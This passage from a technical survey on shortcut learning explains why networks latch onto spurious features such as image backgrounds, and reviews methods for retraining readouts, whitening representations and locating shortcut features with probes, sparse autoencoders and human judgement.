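Each input in their model is a list of $d$ numbers, all either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they are equal. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR) and can be written as $y = -x_1x_2$. Neither of these two numbers predicts the label on its own. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the share of exceptions. The remaining numbers are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains on fresh examples at every step.

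The proof tracks how strongly each hidden unit responds to the XOR pattern and to $x_3$. In a very short first phase, the unit's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as its output weight, so the unit pushes the prediction towards $x_3$. The weight on $x_3$ then grows exponentially. The XOR weight grows at a comparable rate but starts much smaller, because its initial push is weaker by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Soon the network's prediction is $x_3$ on almost every input.

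In the last and longest phase, the XOR weight almost stops growing. The network already classifies most examples correctly and confidently by the shortcut, and such examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Up to constant factors, the shortcut weight $w$ now changes at each step by

$$w^{(t+1)} - w^{(t)} \approx \eta\, w^{(t)}\left(1-\lambda-\psi(\bar\gamma^{(t)})\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar\gamma$ is the average size of the network's scores and $\psi$ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The weight grows until the network's confidence in the shortcut, $\psi(\bar\gamma)$, reaches the shortcut's actual reliability, $1-\lambda$.

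The theorem covers the case where exceptions are very rare, with $\lambda$ far below $1/\log d$. As $d$ grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the others. Premise 2 is therefore false for this network, even though by then it has seen enough examples to learn XOR if the shortcut had not been there.

A fixed share of exceptions, as in Waterbirds, is outside the theorem. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, the shortcut weight overshot, shrank again, and some hidden units then learned XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised single unit. Once its shortcut weight has settled, its XOR weight grows at the rate

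$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the core feature takes a little over three times as long to catch up at 1%.

The simplicity of the shortcut also matters. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had earlier tested longer versions of XOR, in which the label is the product of several $\pm1$ inputs and the shortcut is the product of fewer, different inputs. Longer products are harder to learn. They measured how long a network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. Simpler shortcuts delayed this, and even one almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The shortcut's reliability made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay increased sharply.

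With unlimited fresh data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the shortcut matched 99% of the labels, but slower learning led to worse final performance when the dataset was limited. Real training sets are limited, so they can contain too few examples that contradict the shortcut for a network to learn the core feature well.

Qiu and colleagues also found that separate subnetworks learned the two features. Almost all the hidden units that first learned the shortcut continued to encode it, while other units gradually learned the core feature. The XOR simulations with enough exceptions produced the same split, and more units learned XOR when exceptions were more common. In both papers, the network kept the shortcut after it had learned the core feature.

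With a split of this kind, one could ablate the shortcut's units without touching the others. But the clearest evidence for it comes from small networks trained on artificial data, and large pretrained networks can separate the features less cleanly. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) reports that bird and background were mixed in the representations of pretrained image networks. Removing individual activations that responded mainly to the background helped in some of these networks but did not fully separate the two features.

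### Retraining the readout

The best-known evidence for premise 2 comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds images in which bird and background were correlated to different degrees, then tested each network on ordinary composites and on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

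| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background independent of bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The training images for the network in the third row included no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The network still classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as one trained only on such images. It had the information needed to identify the bird, even though the background had been overriding the bird in its predictions.

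The readout was the same in both tests, so these results also bear on premise 5. Removing the background from the picture was enough to get good predictions without retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a composite is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If the two contributions add, removing one leaves the other intact. Ablation has to separate them inside the network, without being given an image of the bird alone.

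Their method for correcting a biased network, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the standard way.
2. Discard the readout and keep all the earlier layers fixed.
3. Make a small balanced set by keeping every example from the rarest group and drawing the same number at random from each other group.
4. Compute the representations of these examples and fit a new readout to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
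5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

The balanced examples came from validation data, which engineers normally set aside to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty. On Waterbirds, the new readout raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

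These were among the best results at the time. The method of Sagawa and colleagues, which needs group labels for the whole training set, had done slightly worse on Waterbirds and slightly better on CelebA. Later work has found cases where retraining the last layer isn't enough, but *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) still describes approaches of this kind as remarkably effective.

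Kirichenko and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the readout because only the readout changed. The earlier layers produced the same representations as before, so the whole improvement came from weighting them differently. On these datasets, standard training had produced representations good enough to tell the birds apart in all four groups, but the readout gave the background too much weight.

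How far this generalises depends partly on pretraining. The Waterbirds networks all started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds, so they may have learned much of the core feature before they were trained on Waterbirds. Darbinyan and colleagues tested this more directly with an ImageNet ResNet-50 that they did not train on Waterbirds. A readout fitted to its representations of the biased training images had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%, while readouts fitted to images with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds averaged 82.9%. Pretraining alone had therefore given the network considerable information about the birds, but fitting the readout to biased data left much of it unused.

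Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder core feature below. The core feature was another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks got 0% accuracy on the worst group in all three versions. A readout fitted to balanced data still gave good accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the vehicles. When the top digit matched only 99% or 95% of labels, the readout recovered the core feature in all three versions, with accuracy close to that of a network trained on the core feature alone.

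This qualifies the earlier result on simplicity bias. A network can represent the core feature even when its output doesn't depend on it. But if a much simpler shortcut always predicts the label correctly in training, the network may also represent the core feature poorly.

A new readout is also limited, even with a good representation, because it can change how much weight the existing features get but can't make the earlier layers extract shape better. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, an ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its readout on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

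Retraining also requires someone to know the spurious attribute and label enough examples of the rare groups, which ablation is supposed to avoid. If such data are available, retraining the readout is an alternative to ablation that takes little compute. Without them, the success of retraining on Waterbirds still shows that the core feature can be present, but it doesn't help anyone identify the shortcut in a new network.

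### Whitening

Holstege and colleagues improved the readout without using labels for the spurious attribute. Before fitting a linear probe, they whitened the representation, centring it and transforming it so that its coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

The reason this helps lies in how the usual fitting method chooses among classifiers. If a linear boundary can separate the training examples, logistic regression with a very small penalty on large weights approaches the maximum-margin classifier. This is the shortest weight vector $\mathbf w$ that satisfies $y_i\mathbf w^\top\mathbf x_i \ge 1$ for every training example. Along a direction with large variance, a small weight is enough to change the score substantially. Such directions are therefore cheap to use. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance along the $k$-th principal direction, and let $v_k$ be the classifier's weight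 on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The quantity to minimise is then

$$\|\mathbf w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird's shape has a variance of 1, the background needs only a twenty-fifth of the squared weight to have the same influence on the score. Whitening removes this advantage by setting every variance $\sigma_k^2$ to 1. It makes the features more equally "available", in Hermann and colleagues' terms, without changing their "predictivity".

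In an artificial example, Holstege and colleagues gave the spurious cue five times the scale of the core cue and made the spurious attribute match the label 90% of the time. Their formula for large samples gives the whitened classifier a weight of about 0.97 on the core cue. The spurious cue's effective weight, after correcting for its scale, is about 0.02.

They then trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and another on CelebA, and fitted linear probes to the final representations of the same biased training images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with whitening was 13.5 percentage points higher than with no preprocessing and 23.6 points higher than with standardisation, which gives each coordinate unit variance but leaves the correlations between them. Whitening also gave a statistically significant improvement on CelebA. Average accuracy, with each group counting equally, improved on both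 datasets.

These gains are good evidence for premise 2. Whitening adds no information about birds or hair, and a linear classifier fitted after whitening is equivalent to one that the original readout could have used instead of the worse one that standard fitting produced.

On MultiNLI there was no significant difference. The task in this dataset is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "never". Whitening made the classifier rely less on high-variance directions, but those directions apparently didn't cause the errors. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a classifier may need it to judge the sentences. Whitening is based on the assumption that high-variance features are more likely to be spurious, so it wouldn't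 help where the core feature has the highest variance.

It can also magnify noise. If a direction has almost no variance in the training sample, scaling it up to the same variance as the others makes it look important when it is uninformative. The researchers used an adjusted estimate of the variances to limit this.

Combining whitening with deep feature reweighting improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The rarest group in the Waterbirds validation set had only 13 images, so each balanced sample had 52 images to fit a readout on 2,048 coordinates. With so few examples, the readout is likely to depend heavily on which directions it can use with small weights, which may be why whitening helped on Waterbirds.

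### Failure without a shortcut

Poor accuracy after a shift does not always come from a shortcut. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove that a network can fail because of background features that have no correlation with the label in training. In their model, an input with label $y = \pm1$ is

$$\mathbf x = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y\,z_j\,\mathbf m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j\,\mathbf m_j$$

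The $\mathbf m_j$ are perpendicular directions, and each $z_j$ is an independent random strength between 0 and 1. The core features are enough to predict every label. The shift changes only the background strengths, which then lie between −1 and 0, so a classifier that ignored the background would be unaffected. A ReLU network with one hidden layer learns to classify the original data almost perfectly but has a large loss on the shifted data.

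The cause is that each ReLU unit comes to be active mainly for one class, and an inactive unit passes back no gradient. For a unit that favours the positive class, the push on its weight for background feature $j$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb E\left[(\mathbf 1_{y=+1} - \mathbf 1_{y=-1})\,\mathbf 1_{\text{active}}\,z_j\right]$$

where each $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a linear network there is no "active" term, and the contributions from the two classes cancel. In the ReLU network, the negative class contributes very little because the unit is rarely active for it. The background strengths are positive in training, so the unit's weight on the background keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues call this feature contamination.

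When the background strengths turn negative, they reduce the unit's input and may switch it off. If the unit switches off, its response to the core feature also disappears. The network had learned the core feature, and a probe on the original data would find it, but part of it is then missing from the hidden layer on the shifted data, where it is needed.

Under the statistical definition, these background features are not spurious, because the probability of each label given the background is one half before and after the shift. A search for features correlated with the label would therefore miss them. In this model, overwriting the background part of the input with its training average should help, since the hidden units would again receive roughly the inputs they received in training. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the background part without already knowing which features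 are core is an open problem.

It is less clear how much this contributes to failures in practice. The researchers trained new networks to reproduce, on the training images, the representations of CLIP and other pretrained image models, which remain useful on shifted data. Each new network had the same architecture as the model it copied. Linear probes on the copies did about as well as probes on the originals when tested on data from the training distribution, but much worse on shifted data. On the datasets related to ImageNet, the copies closed only about half the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the pretrained ones. They did even worse on wildlife photographs and on a collection of images in different styles.

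Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the difference, since any in the original representation should affect both models. This argument isn't conclusive, because a copy might reproduce part of the original's representation from the wrong cue, such as inferring "dog" from grass, and match it on the training images but fail elsewhere. They do have other evidence for their explanation. Units in the trained copies were active mainly for a few classes, and this selectivity fell on shifted data. When they added red borders unrelated to the labels to small photographs, colour also appeared in visualisations of what a deep network had learned.

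### What premise 2 can claim

Premise 2 is plausible for a network whose pretraining covered the core feature, or for one that saw enough exceptions to the shortcut. It is much less plausible for a network trained from scratch on data where a very simple shortcut never fails. The biased set of male professors and female nurses has no exceptions, so any knowledge of the professions that remains after ablation probably comes largely from the language model's pretraining. The classifier trained on that set did classify some examples in its worst group correctly, which a rule based only on gender could not have done.

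The most direct check is to fit a new readout to balanced data. Its accuracy is also an approximate upper limit on the accuracy that ablation in the last representation can reach. Setting one direction to zero and then applying the original linear readout is equivalent to applying some other linear readout to the unaltered representation, so it can't do better than the best linear readout for the same test. If a readout fitted to plenty of balanced data still performs badly, ablation at that layer has little chance of working without changes to the earlier layers.

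A good result on this check is necessary but not sufficient, because removing the spurious feature may still damage the core feature or leave it with too little weight in the readout. The balanced data must also resemble the data the network will be used on. A test on familiar photographs, even with balanced groups, cannot show whether the core feature weakens on different kinds of photographs.

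## How shortcut features are found inside a network

Researchers must locate a shortcut before they can ablate it, even if the network has also learned the core feature. The third premise of the argument is that they can locate it without labelled data from the new distribution. Methods for doing so differ mainly in what they need besides the trained network. Some need examples labelled for the suspected attribute, such as the background of each picture. Others need training data from several sources, or a person to judge candidate features one by one. One recent method needs none of these, but it finds the images that a shortcut affects, not the shortcut itself.

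### Labels for the suspected attribute

Someone who already suspects a shortcut can look for a direction in the representation that corresponds to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call such a direction a concept activation vector (CAV). To find one for water backgrounds, an analyst would do the following:

1. Collect pictures that show water, and random pictures for comparison.
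2. Run both sets through the network and record their representations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of representations.
4. Take the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length one, as the CAV.

A CAV is therefore the weight vector of a linear probe. Kim and colleagues use it to measure how much a small step in that direction would change the network's score for a class. If $\mathbf h$ is an input's representation, $s_k(\mathbf h)$ is the score that the later layers compute from it for class $k$, and $\mathbf v$ is the CAV, then the sensitivity is

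$$S_k(\mathbf h) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{s_k(\mathbf h + \epsilon \mathbf v) - s_k(\mathbf h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla s_k(\mathbf h)\cdot \mathbf v$$

For each class, they calculate the share of images for which this number is positive. Even two random sets of pictures produce a vector, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discard the concept if its share does not differ significantly from one half.

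The concept activation vector (CAV) method was tested on four networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each. In one training set the word always named the right class, and in the others random words replaced some or all of the correct ones. Each network's accuracy on photographs without words then showed how much it had relied on the object. The CAV scores closely matched these results. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction, were much less useful. Fifty people shown these maps correctly identified whether the object or the word was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In widely used image networks, the CAV method also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

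The labelled pictures do not have to come from the training data, and about 30 per concept were enough in one of the paper's tests. Outside data is also useful for the biased set of male professors and female nurses, because a probe trained on that set cannot separate gender from profession. An analyst could instead look for the gender direction in biographies from other occupations.

When the examples come from the training data, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, advise taking them all from one class. If all the examples are waterbirds, for instance, some on land and some on water, the kind of bird can't contribute to the difference. They also describe a variant that is less sensitive to noise, which divides the covariance between the representation and the attribute label by the variance of the label.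 For a label of 0 or 1, this is the mean representation with the attribute minus the mean without it.

### Scoring the latents of a sparse autoencoder

A CAV can point in any direction, whereas an SAE supplies a fixed dictionary of directions to choose from. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, rank its latents with a probe attribution score. Let $\mathbf p$ be the weights of a linear probe for the attribute, $\mathbf v_i$ the direction of latent $i$, and $\bar f_i^{+}$ and $\bar f_i^{-}$ its average activation on inputs with and without the attribute. The score is

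$$I_i = (\mathbf v_i \cdot \mathbf p)\,(\bar f_i^{+} - \bar f_i^{-})$$

A latent with activation $f_i$ adds $f_i\mathbf v_i$ to the representation, so it adds $f_i(\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf p)$ to the probe's output. $I_i$ is the average of this contribution over inputs with the attribute, minus the average over inputs without it. If the probe reads the same layer as the SAE, setting the latent to zero narrows the gap between the two groups' average probe outputs by exactly $I_i$.

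Suppose the representation has two components and a probe for "female" has weights (3, 1). The analyst scores three latents on biographies in which most women are nurses and most men are professors.

| Latent responds to | Direction | Direction · probe weights | Mean activation, women | Mean activation, men | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female pronouns | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
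| Commas | (1, 0) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Hospital words | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The comma latent is more active than the pronoun latent and equally well aligned with the probe, but its score is low because it is active for everyone. The hospital latent gets a substantial score even though it responds to profession. If men and women in the data had the same jobs, its two averages would be about equal and its score close to zero. Ablating every latent that scores above 1 on the biased data would therefore remove evidence about profession along with gender.

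The analyst also has to decide how many of the top-ranked latents to take. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger models needed more, and they consider the best number an open problem.

### When the search follows the wrong cue

A probe is itself a classifier trained on examples, so it can learn its own shortcuts. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this with 148 kinds of object and a standard ImageNet network. For "horse", they trained a probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them as containing one. They trained a second probe to separate these 50 mistakes from ordinary pictures without horses.

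Probes trained without any examples of the intended object, such as a horse, still detected it with 74% average accuracy on balanced test data, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. They must have used things that tend to appear with the object. The ordinary probes apparently did much the same, because the average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions for an object was 0.62. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the intended attribute, and ablating the direction might remove other things that tend to appear with that attribute.

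Correlations in the examples can also make a network appear to rely on an attribute that it never learned to use. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without the outline of a microscope lens, so it could not have learned to rely on this artefact. They then tested it on sets of images in which they had added the artefact to more and more of the melanomas. The share of total importance that the linear probe assigned to the artefact rose to as much as 12%.

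Their method, ICON, considers all the suspected concepts together. It divides the variance of a representation among the concepts and the label, assigning shared variance to whichever contributes most strongly. In the last two layers of the classifier trained without the artefact, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variance to the artefact. Across classifiers trained with the artefact in a growing share of melanoma images, up to 90%, the artefact's share of the variance in the final scores that the listed concepts and labels explained rose to 43%.

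ICON also reports how much of the variance the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large unexplained share may mean that the list is missing a shortcut, though it doesn't identify which one. It may also mean that the network has encoded a listed concept in a form that a linear method cannot detect.

Even a latent that really does track the attribute may be a poor choice for ablation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared scores based on association with an estimate based on gradients. If ablation changes the representation by $\Delta(\mathbf h)$ and the model's output is $F(\mathbf h)$, their estimate of its effect is

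$$\alpha = \mathbb E\left[\Delta(\mathbf h)\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf h)\right]$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per input. Across four pairs of a language model and a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases where ablation had any effect. Linear probes were right in 17–35% of those cases, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because they use only the last position in the text and so predict no change for a latent that is active only earlier. In one example, the model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent ranked first by an association score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", whereas ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

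The choice of probe determines what the attribution score of Karvonen and colleagues measures. If $\mathbf p$ holds the weights of the biased classifier, and that classifier reads the SAE's layer directly, the score measures the latent's effect on the classifier's output. If $\mathbf p$ comes from a separate probe for gender, a high score shows only that the latent carries information about gender.

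### Several training sources

An analyst with data from several sources can look for unstable features without naming any attribute in advance. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules. The classifiers are linear and read a language model's representations. The training data combined 18 public datasets, six with only malicious prompts and five with only harmless ones. Any cue that reveals which of these eleven datasets a prompt came from also reveals its label. For example, email formatting might identify the Enron collection, which is entirely harmless.

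Fomin measured the damage by training a classifier on all but one dataset and testing it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The metric was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training.

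The same procedure gives a test for individual features. Let $w_j$ be the classifier's weight on SAE latent $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$. The latent's coefficient retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a latent has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Leaving out one dataset at a time usually gives a weight between 1.8 and 2.1, but leaving out one particular dataset gives 0.1. The latent's retention is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05, so its usefulness depends almost entirely on that dataset. A negative retention means that the weight changed sign. Fomin classed a latent as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5.

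Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, this test flagged 14 (28%) for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. These numbers depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 would flag 14% and one of 0.7 would flag 56%. Eight of Llama's 14 were "pure" shortcuts, which were active about equally often on malicious and harmless prompts but helped identify a dataset. The other six were "context-dependent". They were clearly more active on malicious prompts, but that association came from particular datasets. One kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. Comparing how often each latent is active in the two classes would have missed these six.

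This test puts the statistical definition of a spurious feature into practice, with each dataset as an environment. But it can also flag core features. Six of the flagged Llama latents depended on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password, and the only other source of such attempts had just 114 examples. A latent that recognised these attacks could lose its weight without Mosscap because the remaining data contained almost no examples of them.

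Ablating the flagged latents also had little effect. Ablating all 14 in Llama changed the AUC on new datasets by only 0.1 percentage points, and ablating the 22 in Gemma improved performance by 0.7 points. Fomin concludes that other features compensate, and so does not claim that the flagged latents cause the poor generalisation. A separate classifier used the SAE latents to identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the information was probably spread over many more latents than the 14, and ablation would work only if the search found most of them.

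### Human judgement of features

When nobody has a particular shortcut in mind and all the data come from one source, a person can inspect the features that the network uses. *Spurious Features Everywhere*, by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, does this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its method, neural PCA, takes the last representation $\phi(x)$ and the readout weights $\mathbf w_k$ for class $k$, and multiplies them component by component to get a vector $\boldsymbol\psi_k(x)$. The entries of this vector, plus a constant $b_k$, add up to the class score.

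Principal component analysis then finds perpendicular directions $\mathbf v_1, \mathbf v_2, \ldots$ along which this vector varies most among the training images of the class. With $\bar{\boldsymbol\psi}_k$ as the average vector for the class and $\mathbf 1$ as a vector of ones, component $l$ contributes

$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf 1\cdot\mathbf v_l)\,\big((\boldsymbol\psi_k(x)-\bar{\boldsymbol\psi}_k)\cdot\mathbf v_l\big)$$

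and the class score is the sum of all the $\alpha_l(x)$ plus $\mathbf 1\cdot\bar{\boldsymbol\psi}_k + b_k$. Each component therefore comes with the amount that it adds to the score, which an ordinary probe does not provide.

To find out what the components represent, the researchers took the 128 with the most variance and, for each one, changed a plain grey image to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. They used a network trained to resist tiny changes to its input, because an ordinary network would have produced meaningless noise. For each class, they kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to that class.

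A human labeller then looked at the generated image for each component, the five training images with the largest $\alpha_l$, and heat maps of the regions responsible. The labeller marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five photographs all contained that thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. A second person checked the 337 marked components, and 322 remained, in 230 classes. One of these components represented a bird feeder for the class "hummingbird". The earlier search that produced the Salient ImageNet dataset had examined individual neurons and missed this feature.

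To check that these features affect predictions, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs that contained the feature but not the object. They ranked the nine million pictures in the OpenImages collection by $\alpha_l$ and chose 75 for each of 100 features. Two people had to agree that a picture showed the feature without the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to assign it to the object's class. The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 7,500 pictures, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds and graffiti without freight cars.

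The set includes only pictures that fooled at least two of the four classifiers, so it can't show how often pictures with only a spurious feature fool a classifier in general. The researchers instead report an AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a genuine picture of the class a higher score for that class than it gives a picture with only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignored the spurious features should have an AUC close to 1.

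| Classifier | Training images | Mean AUC over 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |

A score of 0.850 means that ViT-B ranked the wrong picture higher in 15% of pairs. The ResNet-50 did worst, but it was also the network in which the researchers had found the features. Training on the larger image collection first probably helps partly because that collection has separate classes for some of the distracting objects, including bird feeders.

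A stricter check on a few classes gives figures closer to a rate. Of the 625 top-ranked pictures that the ResNet-50 labeled "freight car", 179 contained no freight car, yet three ordinary classifiers also gave them that label. For "hummingbird" the number was 77. These features can cause such errors without lowering accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test, because its pictures rarely show a hummingbird feeder without the bird. Neuhaus and colleagues also use the marked components in SpuFix, a method for removing the effect of spurious features.

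People can also judge explanations in groups, using spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It makes a heat map of the influential pixels in each image and clusters similar maps. If half the zeros in a set of handwritten digits are red, for instance, one cluster contains the digits that the network classified by colour and another contains those it classified by shape. A person then decides which clusters reflect a shortcut. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few examples contradicted the shortcut. Those few examples are the most important to label for retraining methods.

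### Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

An SAE gives a person or a language model many candidate features that already have readable descriptions. In SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues, a person judges these features. Karvonen and colleagues instead had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how closely each feature was related to gender and to profession. Its agreement with human ratings was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model also tended to miss real relations between the features and these concepts.

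Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs offer anything that simpler methods lack. In one task, the classifier had to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. A single latent achieved an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked how the texts ended and found a flaw in the dataset that was unrelated to writing style: the generated texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones more often ended in a space.

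They then found that an SAE was not necessary. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on the same representations and applied it to 2.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, where its output was highest on punctuation. Similarly, in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, an SAE latent picked out sentences with apparently wrong labels, and logistic regression did too.

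SAEs still have some advantages over probes. Their latents often come with published descriptions, and an SAE can separate several cues that a single probe would combine into one score. But the descriptions can be wrong. One latent identified places in Italy almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), but its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. A judge who relied on that description might discard a core feature.

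Identifying spurious latents also brought only small gains on shifted data. Kantamneni and colleagues built classifiers from eight latents each and had a language model rank the latents by relevance. On two of the three tasks they examined, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. For detecting the phrase "living room", the most relevant latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. A better search for shortcuts would not have helped in that case, since the core feature had failed.

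### Finding affected examples instead of features

Some methods look for training examples that contradict the shortcut instead of inspecting features. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) starts from the idea that a network's predictions should change more easily on the Waterbirds images it has memorised than on those it classifies by the background. Kumar blurred every training image enough to destroy fine detail but preserve the general layout and colours, then recorded whether the fully trained network changed its prediction.

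The network changed its prediction for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% of landbirds and 3.5% of waterbirds against their usual backgrounds. The method needs no background labels and takes only two passes through the network per image. When Kumar retrained the network with more weight on the flagged images, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. These results come from one dataset and a single training run per method.

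This procedure doesn't identify anything to ablate. One could try to derive a direction by comparing the average representations of flagged and unflagged images within a class. By Kumar's figures, about half of the flagged waterbirds are on land, compared with fewer than 2% of the unflagged ones, so the difference between the averages should partly reflect the background. But it would also reflect anything else that makes a prediction fragile, such as a small or partly hidden bird. Zheng and colleagues similarly compare activations on correctly and incorrectly classified examples.

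Blurring also relies on the shortcut surviving the blur better than the core feature does, as scenery survives better than the details of a bird. If the shortcut were a small watermark and the core feature a large outline, blurring would destroy the shortcut and might change the predictions for the ordinary images instead of the exceptions.

### Deciding that a feature is unwanted

As Alavi's argument implies, none of these methods can determine from the network and its training data alone that a feature is unwanted. With a CAV, the analyst decides by choosing the concept. Coefficient retention relies on the datasets someone has collected and on the assumption that a feature tied to one of them should be removed. Neural PCA relies on the labeller's idea of what belongs to the class, and automated versions of SHIFT use a language model to decide.

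A feature can be spurious for one class but not for another in the same network. Neuhaus and colleagues found that a jet of water made classifiers predict "fireboat" even for pictures of fountains. The jet is spurious for "fireboat", but it is part of what makes something a fountain. Removing it from the representation for every class could prevent the false "fireboat" predictions but make the network worse at recognizing fountains.

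Premise 3 is thus plausible if someone knows enough about the task or the likely shift to have a reason to expect that a feature will stop being useful. They don't need labelled examples from the new distribution.

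## The difference between encoding a feature and relying on it

Finding a direction or a latent for an attribute does not show that the network uses it. Premise 1 assumes that the network relies on the attribute, which needs separate evidence.

A network encodes an attribute at a layer if a probe can predict the attribute from that layer's representation. It relies on the attribute if changing only that attribute changes the network's prediction. Under the standard used in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a bird classifier that doesn't rely on the background gives the same label when only the background is swapped.

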